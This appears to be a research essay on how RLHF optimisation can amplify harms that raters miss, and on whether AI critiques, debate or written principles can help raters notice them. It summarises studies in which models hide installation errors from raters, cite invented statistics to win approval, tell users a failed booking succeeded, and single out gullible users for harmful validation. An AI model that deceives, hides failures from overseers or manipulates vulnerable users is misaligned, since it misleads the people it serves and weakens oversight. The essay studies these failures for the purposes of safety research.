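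If a hungry, overwhelmed person asks to be told what to do, telling them to eat is not clearly harmful. The researchers found that their grader sometimes judged replies with identical advice differently because only one added a phrase such as "but you know best". In those cases, the grader was itself using wording as a proxy for harm. It also gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference. The researchers conclude that the true effect may be smaller than they measured.

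The result counts against a strong version of the hopeful reading. Claude models can identify disempowerment, though imperfectly, when given a description of it, yet a preference model of similar size did not penalise it without being prompted to. But the flat average has several possible explanations. The preference model may give the harm almost no weight. It may penalise false beliefs and reward decisive instructions, so the two effects cancel out. Or its training data may have combined labels from users who liked the harmful responses with labels from raters who were looking for the harm. Anthropic has not published those labels, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. Sharma and colleagues recommend training preference models explicitly on users' empowerment, which would mean asking raters or AI graders about it by name.

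## What optimisation does with a harm the raters miss

If raters miss a harm, the reward model learns to give it a weight of about zero, so training neither rewards nor penalises the harm directly. But training changes other qualities of the replies, and a harm that tends to accompany one of those qualities will become more or less common along with it.

### More warmth and more dependence

Suppose that when the policy makes its replies to the lonely user warmer, each unit of warmth adds k units of dependence-building. If the true value of a reply is still its warmth minus twice its dependence-building, then:

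true value = warmth − 2 × k × warmth = (1 − 2k) × warmth

The reward model's score counts only warmth, so training adds warmth whatever the value of k. When k is 0.3, each extra unit of warmth raises the true value by 0.4 points, and the user is better off overall even though the raters missed the harm. When k is above 0.5, more warmth lowers the true value. At a k of 0.8, for example, each unit adds one point to the score and takes 0.6 points off the true value.

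Faint unease among raters would only slightly weaken the incentive towards warmth. If each unit of warmth brings k units of dependence-building, and raters take off 0.2 points for each of those, a unit of warmth still adds 1 − 0.2k points to the score, which is 0.84 when k is 0.8. Training would stop favouring warmth only if k reached 5.

The cost of warmth may also grow as replies get warmer. If dependence-building equals 0.1 × warmth², for example, replies improve at first and then get worse:

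| Warmth | Dependence-building | Reward model's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2.5 | 0.625 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 6 | −1.2 |

A developer who ran a careful trial at a warmth of 2 would find, correctly, that slightly warmer replies are better for users. The score does not show the turning point at 2.5. The penalty for moving away from the reference model limits how far training goes, but it limits good changes as well as bad ones, and the developer must choose its strength without seeing the last column.

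### Which way an unscored harm moves

A policy can be warm without being possessive, so k depends on which kinds of warm reply it tends to write. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a behaviour more common. They consider an ideal policy that trades off the score against the penalty perfectly. It produces each reply y with this probability:

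new probability of y = starting probability of y × e^(β × r(y)) / Z

Here r(y) is the reply's score, β is larger when the penalty is weaker, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 1, a one-point lead in score makes a reply 2.7 times as likely as before, relative to its rival. It follows that:

change in how often the harm occurs = Cov(harm, e^(β × r)) / Z

The covariance is positive if the starting model's harmful replies to a prompt tend to have higher values of e^(β × r) than its harmless ones. This can happen even if the harm has no effect on the score.

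As an illustration, suppose half of the starting model's replies to the lonely user are warm and score 2, half are cool and score 1, and 40% of all replies build dependence. The reward model gives dependence-building no weight in any of these cases:

| Warm replies that build dependence | Cool replies that build dependence | Before training | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
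| 60% | 20% | 40% | 49% | 58% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 20% | 60% | 40% | 31% | 22% |

An unscored harm can therefore rise, stay level or fall. When researchers used Anthropic's preference model to select replies, the share of disempowering replies hardly changed, which is consistent with the middle row. Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule, and with four draws it would raise the share in the first row from 40% to 57.5%.

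Shapira and colleagues tested their account on sycophancy. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers used best-of-N sampling, sycophancy rose with N on those prompts and fell on the others. The same reward model can therefore make a policy more sycophantic on some questions and less on others, and an average over all prompts could hide both changes.

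One of their results is encouraging for cases where raters react to a harm they cannot name. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the average score gap between agreeing and correcting replies depends on the average log-odds of raters' choices, so a few strong reactions can outweigh many mild ones. Suppose raters favour the agreeing reply 55% of the time in nine pairs but only 10% of the time in a tenth. The nine pairs contribute about +0.2 each, or +1.8 in total, and the tenth contributes −2.2, so the reward model slightly favours correction on average. Raters who clearly recoil from the worst cases can thus protect against milder ones, if the reward model treats both as the same kind of case.

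The theory assumes unlimited labels and perfect optimisation, and the tests covered only factual questions on which the user had stated a view. A developer who wants to apply the theory to another harm, or adapt the remedy that Shapira and colleagues propose, needs a way to detect that harm. Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the score whenever a reply endorses a false belief.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

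In the warmth example, the harm arises as a side effect. When raters judge from incomplete evidence, training can also reward the policy for controlling what they see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI agent that sees everything relevant to its task while the rater sees only part of it, such as a log file.

Lang and colleagues assume that the rater forms a belief about what happened in each of two logs, uses that belief to estimate how good each one was, and chooses between them according to the Bradley-Terry formula. The developer has unlimited comparisons but treats the choices as if the rater had seen everything. Under these assumptions, the reward model learns how good the agent's work looks to the rater, and training finds the policy whose work looks best. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not reason so neatly, and they expect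 the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

That policy can go wrong in two ways compared with the policy that is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation: raters overestimate its work more, and it looks better to them as a result.
- Overjustification: raters underestimate its work less, but the effort spent on proving its worth makes the work itself worse.

Their main theorem concerns cases where no policy both looks best and is truly best. In those cases, if the same events always produce the same log, the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

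In one of their examples, the agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics chips. The second installation fails. When the error message appears in the log, the rater values the work at −4. If the agent adds a short instruction that discards error messages, the log shows only the driver installation, and the rater values the work at +1. With this five-point difference, the rater prefers the version that hides the failure more than 99% of the time.

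If a log never mentions CUDA, the agent may have skipped the installation, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the error. A rater who suspects the second strongly enough will mark such logs down, and the agent will gain nothing by hiding errors. But a rater can also be too suspicious. In a companion example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so a suspicious rater assumes that nothing happened, and the agent learns to print long logs that the rater dislikes reading.

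Developers could try to correct for what raters cannot see. In four simulated tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version given the rater's beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. Real developers do not know their raters' beliefs so exactly. Even if they did, the raters' choices may fit several reward functions, some of which still favour hiding errors.

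### A missing concept and a missing observation

The rater in the CUDA example knows what an error is and would object on seeing one. A rater with no concept of dependence-building can already see all of response A, so a fuller log would not help them recognise the harm. The reply about the expensive course is like the CUDA example, because the rater lacks only the fact that the buyers were invented.

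The theorem still applies, because its proof subtracts a policy's true value from its apparent value, and that works the same way whatever causes the raters' error. Suppose the best policy is worth 5 points but looks like 4, while the policy that looks best is worth 3 but looks like 6. Raters rate the first one point too low and the second three points too high, so with the second they must be overestimating more, underestimating less, or both.

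Suppose one policy always gives response A and another always gives response B. Raters without the concept judge the policies by warmth, valuing A at 2 and B at 1, but the true values are 0 for A and 1 for B. Moving from B to A raises the overestimate from 0 to 2 points, which meets the definition of deceptive inflation.

"Deceptive" is a misleading word for this case, though. Lang and colleagues borrow a definition of deception as the systematic creation of false beliefs, but a rater who has never thought about dependence may have no belief about it. They also assume that the rater already attaches a value to everything that could happen. A rater without the concept may have no settled view of how bad dependence is, and the "true value" would then have to come from someone else's judgement, such as the decision to count it double.

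Showing raters the full log, or letting them question the agent, would expose the hidden error but would not give them a concept they lack. Lang and colleagues come close to this problem in their limitations section, where they write that people in complex settings form beliefs about only some features of a situation. They suggest modelling those features in future work, but that model would also omit any harm for which the rater has no concept.

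### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether something like deceptive inflation happens with real people. In one task, based on the QuALITY dataset, a model read a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, based on programming problems from the APPS dataset, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, and paid them more for correct judgements.

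In "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF", researchers trained a model to answer questions about passages. They did this twice, once with a reward model fitted to judgements of arguments about such passages and once with one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate how the evaluators checked code. After training, evaluators approved more of the models' work, but its correctness barely improved.

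The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct:

| | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | +24.1 points |
| QuALITY, reward model from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | +23.5 points |
| APPS | 29.6% | 47.9% | +18.3 points |

The rises of 24.1% and 18.3% in the paper's summary are percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators accepted wrong outputs about 60% more often in both cases.

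The evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained models' outputs. They used the full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's. The trained question-answering models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. In one case, an evaluator accepted a wrong answer because its argument cited statistics the model had made up. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set.

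Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found serious problems. The software had cut the passages so short during training that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward models were never given the passage. The policy therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could score an argument only by how it sounded.

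Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups, the one with the Chatbot Arena reward model, using a newer language model, the full passages and some smaller fixes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy barely improved, though it no longer fell as the score rose. They had too little computing power to test the other question-answering set-up, and they did not repeat the study with people. They also found that the software had cut off around a third of the programming problems.

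Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the review, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that many companies have to shorten their training texts, and that withholding the passage imitates the conditions of real raters, who have no time to check a long article.

The reply has some force, but the experiment still illustrates training on a reward that carries almost no information about correctness. A reward model whose raters missed a harm has similarly little information about that harm. In the experiment, the policy improved what the reward could measure, and people then found its mistakes harder to spot. This does not establish that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading, since a developer who gives both models the passage may get a more accurate policy. Everyone involved knew what a wrong answer was, so the harm was one that people could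 name but did not perceive.

### Manipulation aimed at two users in a hundred

Optimisation can also lead a model to find the few people whose approval is easiest to win. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on feedback from users simulated by other language models. The users discussed personal problems, asked for help with bookings or advice on risky choices, or raised political questions. The researchers repeatedly collected conversations and trained the model towards those users rated best and away from those they rated worst.

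When every user gave feedback that a model could exploit, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged users who wanted to return to drugs, and told others it had made a booking when the booking system had failed. The users who were told this could not see the error, so the booking case resembles the CUDA example.

The researchers then made only some of the users in the personal conversations exploitable. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to identify them and treated the rest appropriately. In one pair of tests, the same man told the model about losing his temper with his staff and his wife. When notes from earlier conversations described him as independent, the model praised him for recognising the harm and suggested exploring its causes. When the notes described him as gullible, the model blamed his family and staff and told him to assert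 his dominance.

Optimisation can favour harmful validation even if only 2% of users are exploitable. Suppose harmful validation scores one point higher than honest advice with exploitable users and one point lower with everyone else. Giving it to everyone changes the average reward by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 points, while giving it only to exploitable users raises the average by 0.02. That gain is small, but nothing offsets it, because the other 98% never receive the replies they would object to.

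Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, including HH-RLHF, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the policy became more subtly manipulative, raising doubts about whether the user really wanted to go instead of lying about a failed booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no deterioration, and after training in which 2% of users were exploitable, the scores matched the original model's.

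The users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them exploitable. The notes about each user's character also made the vulnerable users easy to identify, although further experiments in which half of the users were exploitable suggested that subtler cues can be enough. The result shows that optimisation can produce targeting of vulnerable users when feedback allows it, but not how often real users' feedback allows it.

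The feedback was also closer to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings than to pairwise comparisons. Williams and colleagues point out that a policy usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators on average. Having strangers compare responses has this advantage, but it disappears when raters judge their own conversations, as the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF did, because their messages give the policy information about them.

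### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, which then ran ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings had probably amplified the shift. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy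 in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. It also tried the update on a small number of users, and the results suggested that they liked it. Such trials measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but the testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks included no test for it. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

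By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then changed its release rules so that testers' impressions of problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, can block a launch even when user tests look good. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let users who want to give direct feedback try a model early.

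The episode supports taking unease seriously even when testers cannot name its cause. The testers had noticed a real problem, though some could describe it only as "slightly off". OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published guidelines discouraged it, so the concept was probably available. But the testers, or the people reading their reports, did not connect the feeling with the word. If they had, someone could have written a set of test prompts and produced a score to weigh against the other numbers.

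However, one success does not show how reliable such unease is. OpenAI does not say how often testers felt an update was off when nothing was wrong with it. Letting impressions block a launch will also delay some harmless models.

The case is weaker evidence about pairwise comparisons, because the new reward signal came from users' ratings of single replies in their own conversations. OpenAI has not said what its primary reward signal consisted of. If it included pairwise comparisons by trained raters, those comparisons may have been what kept sycophancy down until the update. OpenAI's user trials do measure side-by-side preferences, and the trial raised no alarm, but the company published no separate figures for those preferences. It also changed several things at once and did not report the effect of removing each, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from users' ratings.

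## Whether AI assistance can show raters what they miss

The testers who felt that the GPT-4o update was "slightly off" might have done more with that feeling if someone had suggested the word "sycophancy". An AI model could offer raters such suggestions for every pair they compare. This is a form of scalable oversight, a family of methods meant to let people supervise AI outputs they could not judge well unaided.

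The help a rater needs depends on what they lack:

| What the rater lacks | Example | Help that might supply it | Whether the rater can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | The other buyers of the expensive course don't exist | Search results | Yes, by reading the sources |
| Attention | "Come to me first" is buried in a long, warm reply | Highlighting the phrase | Yes, by rereading it |
| A concept | The rater has never considered that an assistant could build dependence | An explanation of what the phrase might do | Only in part |

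Scalable oversight assumes that checking a claim is easier than coming up with it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bug in a program, which is easier to confirm than to find. The assumption holds for the invented buyers, but only partly for dependence-building. A rater can confirm that the phrase is there, but not what it would do to a lonely person over several months.

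### Critiques written by AI models

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to point out flaws in summaries. They also had people write misleading summaries and record the flaw hidden in each one. Reviewers who saw eight of the model's critiques found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for reviewers without help. The summaries' writers judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' criticisms valid, against 73% for unassisted reviewers, so the improvement didn't come simply from accepting more bad criticisms. Reviewers had the original text and could check each critique against it, so the critiques mainly directed their attention.

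The researchers had first tried giving critiques to people who were comparing two responses. Human-written critiques made the comparisons more accurate, but the improvement from the model's critiques was small enough to be due to chance. They measured accuracy against the combined verdict of five unassisted people, which would be a poor standard for a harm that most people miss. If a critique helped a rater notice that a response encouraged dependence, and the rater chose differently from the five who had missed it, that choice would count as an error.

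Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4, to critique code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs, described each bug, and then rated several critiques of the altered program. The researchers trained a reward model on the ratings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although they had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. It also reported more nonexistent bugs than they did, but contractors who worked with CriticGPT reported fewer than it did alone.

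CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got similarly poor ratings. Some of that gap may come from selection, since the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged. Even so, raters had approved many answers whose faults they accepted once a critique described them.

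A developer could use the same method to train a critic to detect replies that encourage dependence, by paying writers to add lines like "come to me first" to ordinary replies. The writers would need to understand the concept of dependence-building already, but the raters who later used the critic would not.

### Evidence without a verdict

A critique mixes evidence with an opinion about it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested the two separately at Google DeepMind. Raters judged whether sentences from Gemini's replies were accurate, and different groups saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's work. The main results cover 280 sentences that the fact-checker was unsure about and judged less accurately than unaided people did.

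Only search results with quotations from the sources, shown without reasoning or a verdict, significantly improved raters' overall accuracy. When the fact-checker's unseen verdict was right, this evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, about the same as the 61.5% for unaided raters. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to as much as 86% when the fact-checker was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing raters two traces that argued for opposite verdicts made no clear difference.

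The evidence no longer helped once the pool of raters had gained practice. Their unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%, and showing them the whole trace, with its verdicts and confidence, now made them less accurate.

These results apply well to the reply about the expensive course, where a search could show that nobody had signed up. For response A, the nearest equivalent to a search is highlighting "come to me first" without comment, and a rater who has no concept of dependence-building may still read the phrase as kindness. The kind of help that was least likely to mislead raters is therefore also the least likely to give them a concept they lack.

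### Debate between AI systems

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. They expected lying convincingly to be harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer.

Much of the early evidence concerned facts that the judge lacked. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies from 2024. Khan and others found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Kenton and others got more mixed results when the debaters lacked that advantage.

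In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of claims about little-known scientific and technical subjects, without giving the debaters any hidden text. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the subject, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% in a group of about 90 people. In a group of 80 who consulted a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. Debate corrected some people, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

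A single adviser is also easy to beat when it has to defend a wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) compared several kinds of assistance with letting people question a capable model that was free to give its best answer, and found no overall improvement across two studies. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate beat a single adviser on claims about COVID-19, but the benefit was greatest for judges who already held mainstream views.

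Kenton and colleagues went further and used debate to train a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker AI judge deciding whether each answer was right. When trained with only the judge, the model learned to get wrong answers past it, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When the researchers also trained a critic to argue against each solution, accuracy peaked about two percentage points higher and stayed there. But in early runs the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit the critic's word count, and they think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge by default.

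In the lonely user's case, debate has an advantage over a single critique. One debater could defend response A's warmth while the other warned about dependence, so the rater would hear both considerations. But debaters in training learn which arguments win. If most raters dismiss points about dependence and reward points about detail, the debaters will stop raising dependence, even with raters who might have understood it.

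### AI feedback from written principles

Another approach has an AI model do part of the raters' work. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant at Anthropic to be harmless without using any human labels about harm. It worked in two stages:

1. A model answered prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. It then criticised each answer according to a written principle and rewrote it, and the researchers trained the model on the rewritten answers.
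2. The new model wrote two replies to each harmful prompt, and an AI model chose the better one according to a principle. The researchers combined these choices with human choices about helpfulness and fitted a preference model to both. The rest of the training followed ordinary RLHF.

Raters don't need a concept of dependence for this to work. Given a principle such as "choose the reply that is less likely to replace the user's friends", the model would favour response B even if every rater preferred A. But somebody has to write that principle, and the researchers chose their ten or so principles in what they call a "fairly ad hoc" way. In one instruction, they ask the model to look for content that is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal". Building dependence could count as harmful, but the list wouldn't lead anyone to think of it.

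The AI also chose between responses only for prompts meant to provoke harm. A message about a quiet weekend would probably have gone to the human raters who judged helpfulness, and they might have picked A. Finally, the researchers evaluated their models by asking crowdworkers to compare them, so the results would not have shown an improvement on a harm that the crowdworkers missed.

Developers already use AI feedback of this kind. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading developer using scalable oversight protocols, in the narrower sense, in production.

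### Testing raters against people who have the concept

Nearly all of these experiments use tasks with known answers, such as planted bugs, mathematics problems and factual claims. Researchers need the answers to tell whether help made people more accurate or only changed their minds. There is no answer key for whether a reply is condescending. The results therefore provide a good deal of evidence about helping raters who lack facts or attention, but little about helping raters who lack the concept they need to recognize a harm.

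An experimental design called sandwiching can test assistance without an answer key. The researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The design uses a model whose ability lies between that of ordinary participants and that of experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who only judge the result at the end.

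This first trial used published answers in place of experts. While chatting with an assistant that often made mistakes, participants answered specialised exam questions and questions about a long story, which they had only five minutes to consult.

| Accuracy | Exam questions | Questions about a story |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
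| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants and the model did better together than either did alone. But only four people's results counted for each task, and participants learned the right answer after every question. They also found the model less useful on questions of interpretation, such as what a story's message was, and said it tended to make things up on those questions. The model dates from 2022, but this limitation may still be relevant because whether a reply is disrespectful is also a question of interpretation.

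A version for cultural disrespect could use the user in Delhi whose Hinglish message an assistant "corrected" into formal Hindi:

1. A panel of Hinglish speakers who can explain why such corrections are condescending judges a set of pairs. In some pairs one reply contains a slight, and in others it only fixes a real spelling mistake.
2. The researchers recruit raters who overlook the slights in a few practice pairs. Screening them beforehand is better than dropping people who do well, as Bowman and colleagues did with one participant in each group of five.
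3. Every rater gets a translation and learns that millions of people speak Hinglish, so that nobody lacks the basic facts. The researchers then randomly assign raters to no further help, highlighted phrases, an AI critique or a debate.
4. The researchers compare each group's choices with the panel's. The panel must not write the assistant's instructions, or the test would show only that the panel can pass on its own concept.

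This test would need only about 200 raters in each group, each judging one pair, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 73% to 60% in how often raters choose the disrespectful reply.

Other harms need different standards. For manipulation, experimenters can set the standard themselves by giving the adviser a hidden aim, as Sabour and colleagues did. For dependence, they could use replies from models whose effect on attachment had already been measured in a month-long trial.

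None of the experiments on assistance described here did this for manipulation or cultural harm. A recent benchmark suggests that agreeing on a standard would be hard. For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), 19 experts in fields such as psychology and communication judged how simulated conversations would affect people. On the four measures that several experts rated, their agreement ranged from 0.12 to 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rater who disagrees with most of the panel may still agree with some members. The fairest target for assisted raters is therefore to agree with panel members as often as the members agree with each other.

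### A critique of the reply to the lonely user

Suppose raters comparing responses A and B also see this critique: "Response A tells the user to come to the assistant first and claims to understand them better than most people will. Someone who is often alone may start turning to the assistant instead of friends. Response B helps the user call somebody."

As before, raters who miss the dependence-building pick A 73% of the time, and raters who see it and count it double pick A 27% of the time. If 80% of the raters who had missed it accept the critique, A's share of their choices falls from 73% to 36%. The critique works without anyone using the term "dependence-building", because it describes in ordinary words what the reply does.

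A more alarming critique, such as a claim that response A will leave the user lonelier, might change even more choices. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues found no discernible effect of that kind. Raters who switched to B because of that claim would produce the same labels as raters who had understood the first critique, but for a reason the evidence doesn't support.

### Learning to see a harm or being persuaded of one

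A changed choice doesn't show whether the rater now sees something in the reply or has just taken the assistant's word for it. Including some false critiques is one way to find out. For example, the assistant could claim that response B's offer to help the user work out what to say builds dependence. A rater who understands the concept can look at B, see that it sends the user towards a friend, and reject the claim.

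To see why this matters, take two imaginary groups of raters who each accept 80% of true critiques:

| | Raters who check the critique | Raters who mostly defer to it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a true critique | 80% | 80% |
| Accept a false critique | 20% | 75% |
| Correct verdicts if 90% of critiques are true | 80% | 74.5% |
| Correct verdicts if 60% of critiques are true | 80% | 58% |

When the assistant is usually right, the two groups produce labels of similar quality. A developer who tested only a good assistant might wrongly conclude that raters had learned to recognise the harm, and would discover the mistake only when the assistant got worse or began to mislead the raters.

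*EduPanel* (2026) uses planted errors in this way. Twelve experts rated teaching videos on their own, then rated them again after seeing an AI model's scores and reasons. The researchers had replaced some of the scores with wrong ones. They warned the experts that the model could be wrong, but didn't tell them about the planted errors.

Another check is whether raters can use the concept later without help. They could compare the reply about the sister's message, which builds dependence without the phrase "I'm always here", with the one about seeing friends first, which contains the phrase but doesn't build dependence. A rater who has only learned to distrust the phrase will pick the wrong reply.

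Carro and colleagues ran a similar check on factual beliefs. Some judges read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related claim the debate had not covered. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as judges who answered about the debated claim. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carried over, but the 95% confidence interval for the 58.4% figure runs from 49% to 67%, so these judges may have been guessing.

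Even a rater who passes both checks may choose response A for its warmth. If an experiment counted every choice of A as a failure to learn, it would be measuring agreement with the researchers' values. It could avoid this by asking raters which response encourages the user to rely more on the assistant and, separately, which response is better overall. The AI helping the raters should assist only with the first question.

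When someone in Carmita Wood's group suggested the term "sexual harassment", each woman could compare it with what had happened to her. A rater who has never been attached to a chatbot has no such memory, and so has to rely more on what the assistant says. Asking raters to choose both before and after they see the critique would at least preserve their first reaction. Jain and colleagues cite evidence that committing to an answer first also makes people less likely to over-rely on AI advice.

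If the assistant recognises a harm more reliably than the raters do, raters who defer to it will produce more accurate labels than those who don't. But their labels will then reflect the assistant's judgement, so the developer should treat them as AI feedback rather than as evidence of what people want.

### Gaps the assistant shares with raters

An assistant trained on human judgements may miss the same harms as the people who trained it. Saunders and colleagues trained their critic on work from the same pool of people it later helped, and CriticGPT learned from contractors' ratings of its critiques. If those contractors had never thought about dependence, they might have seen a critique that mentioned it as a nitpick, and training would have made CriticGPT less likely to mention it.

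The main reply is that a language model learns most of its concepts from text, some of it written by people who had concepts that many raters lack. Claude graded disempowerment in the study by Sharma and colleagues, which suggests that a model can apply such a concept once someone describes it.

Saunders and colleagues add a reason why critics might do better than reward models. If nobody had discovered a common security flaw, raters would approve code that contained it, and so would a reward model trained on their labels. But raters could confirm the flaw if someone described it, so a critic trained to make points that people can confirm might learn to report it. The same argument applies to a harm without a name, as long as raters recognise it from a description.

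However, a model may detect a problem without reporting it. Saunders and colleagues found that their models could often classify an answer as flawed without being able to describe the flaw, and saw no clear sign that this gap was smaller in larger models. Asking the assistant about specific harms would help, but only with harms the developer has thought of.

The text may also lack the concept. In *Bridging Psychometric and Content Development Practices with AI* (2025), specialists used AI tools to review Hawaiian-language tests. The tools helped to organise technical material, but they mistook some features of Hawaiian grammar for errors, missed figurative meanings, and gave interpretations that lacked the sense of relationship central to Hawaiian ways of understanding. An assistant that mistook correct grammar for an error would favour the reply that "corrects" someone's language. Where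 most of a community's knowledge is spoken, or little of its writing is online, talking with its members is a better source of concepts than a model.

### Who decides what the assistant points out

An assistant that comments on thousands of pairs can also spread one organisation's idea of harm. If its instructions mention dependence but not loneliness, it will point out the risk of response A much more often than the comfort it offers. Harm lists for human raters raise the same worry, but a critique is harder to ignore than an item on a list because it applies the category to the reply the rater is reading.

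Bai and colleagues answer that developers cannot avoid choosing principles for their models, even if those principles stay hidden or implicit. Writing them down makes them easier to dispute. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) points out that people can read a list of principles, whereas ordinary human feedback sets a model's values only implicitly, through a very large number of labels. But reading the list doesn't give people a say in it. Bai and colleagues wrote that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop the principles, and that the principles should vary with where and how people use the model.

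Published principles also don't show how the assistant applies them. An instruction to "respect the user's culture" could lead one model to defend Hinglish and another to replace it with formal Hindi. Developers could publish samples of the critiques that raters see and report how often each kind changed raters' choices. Outsiders could then check whether the assistant ever objects to formal Hindi.
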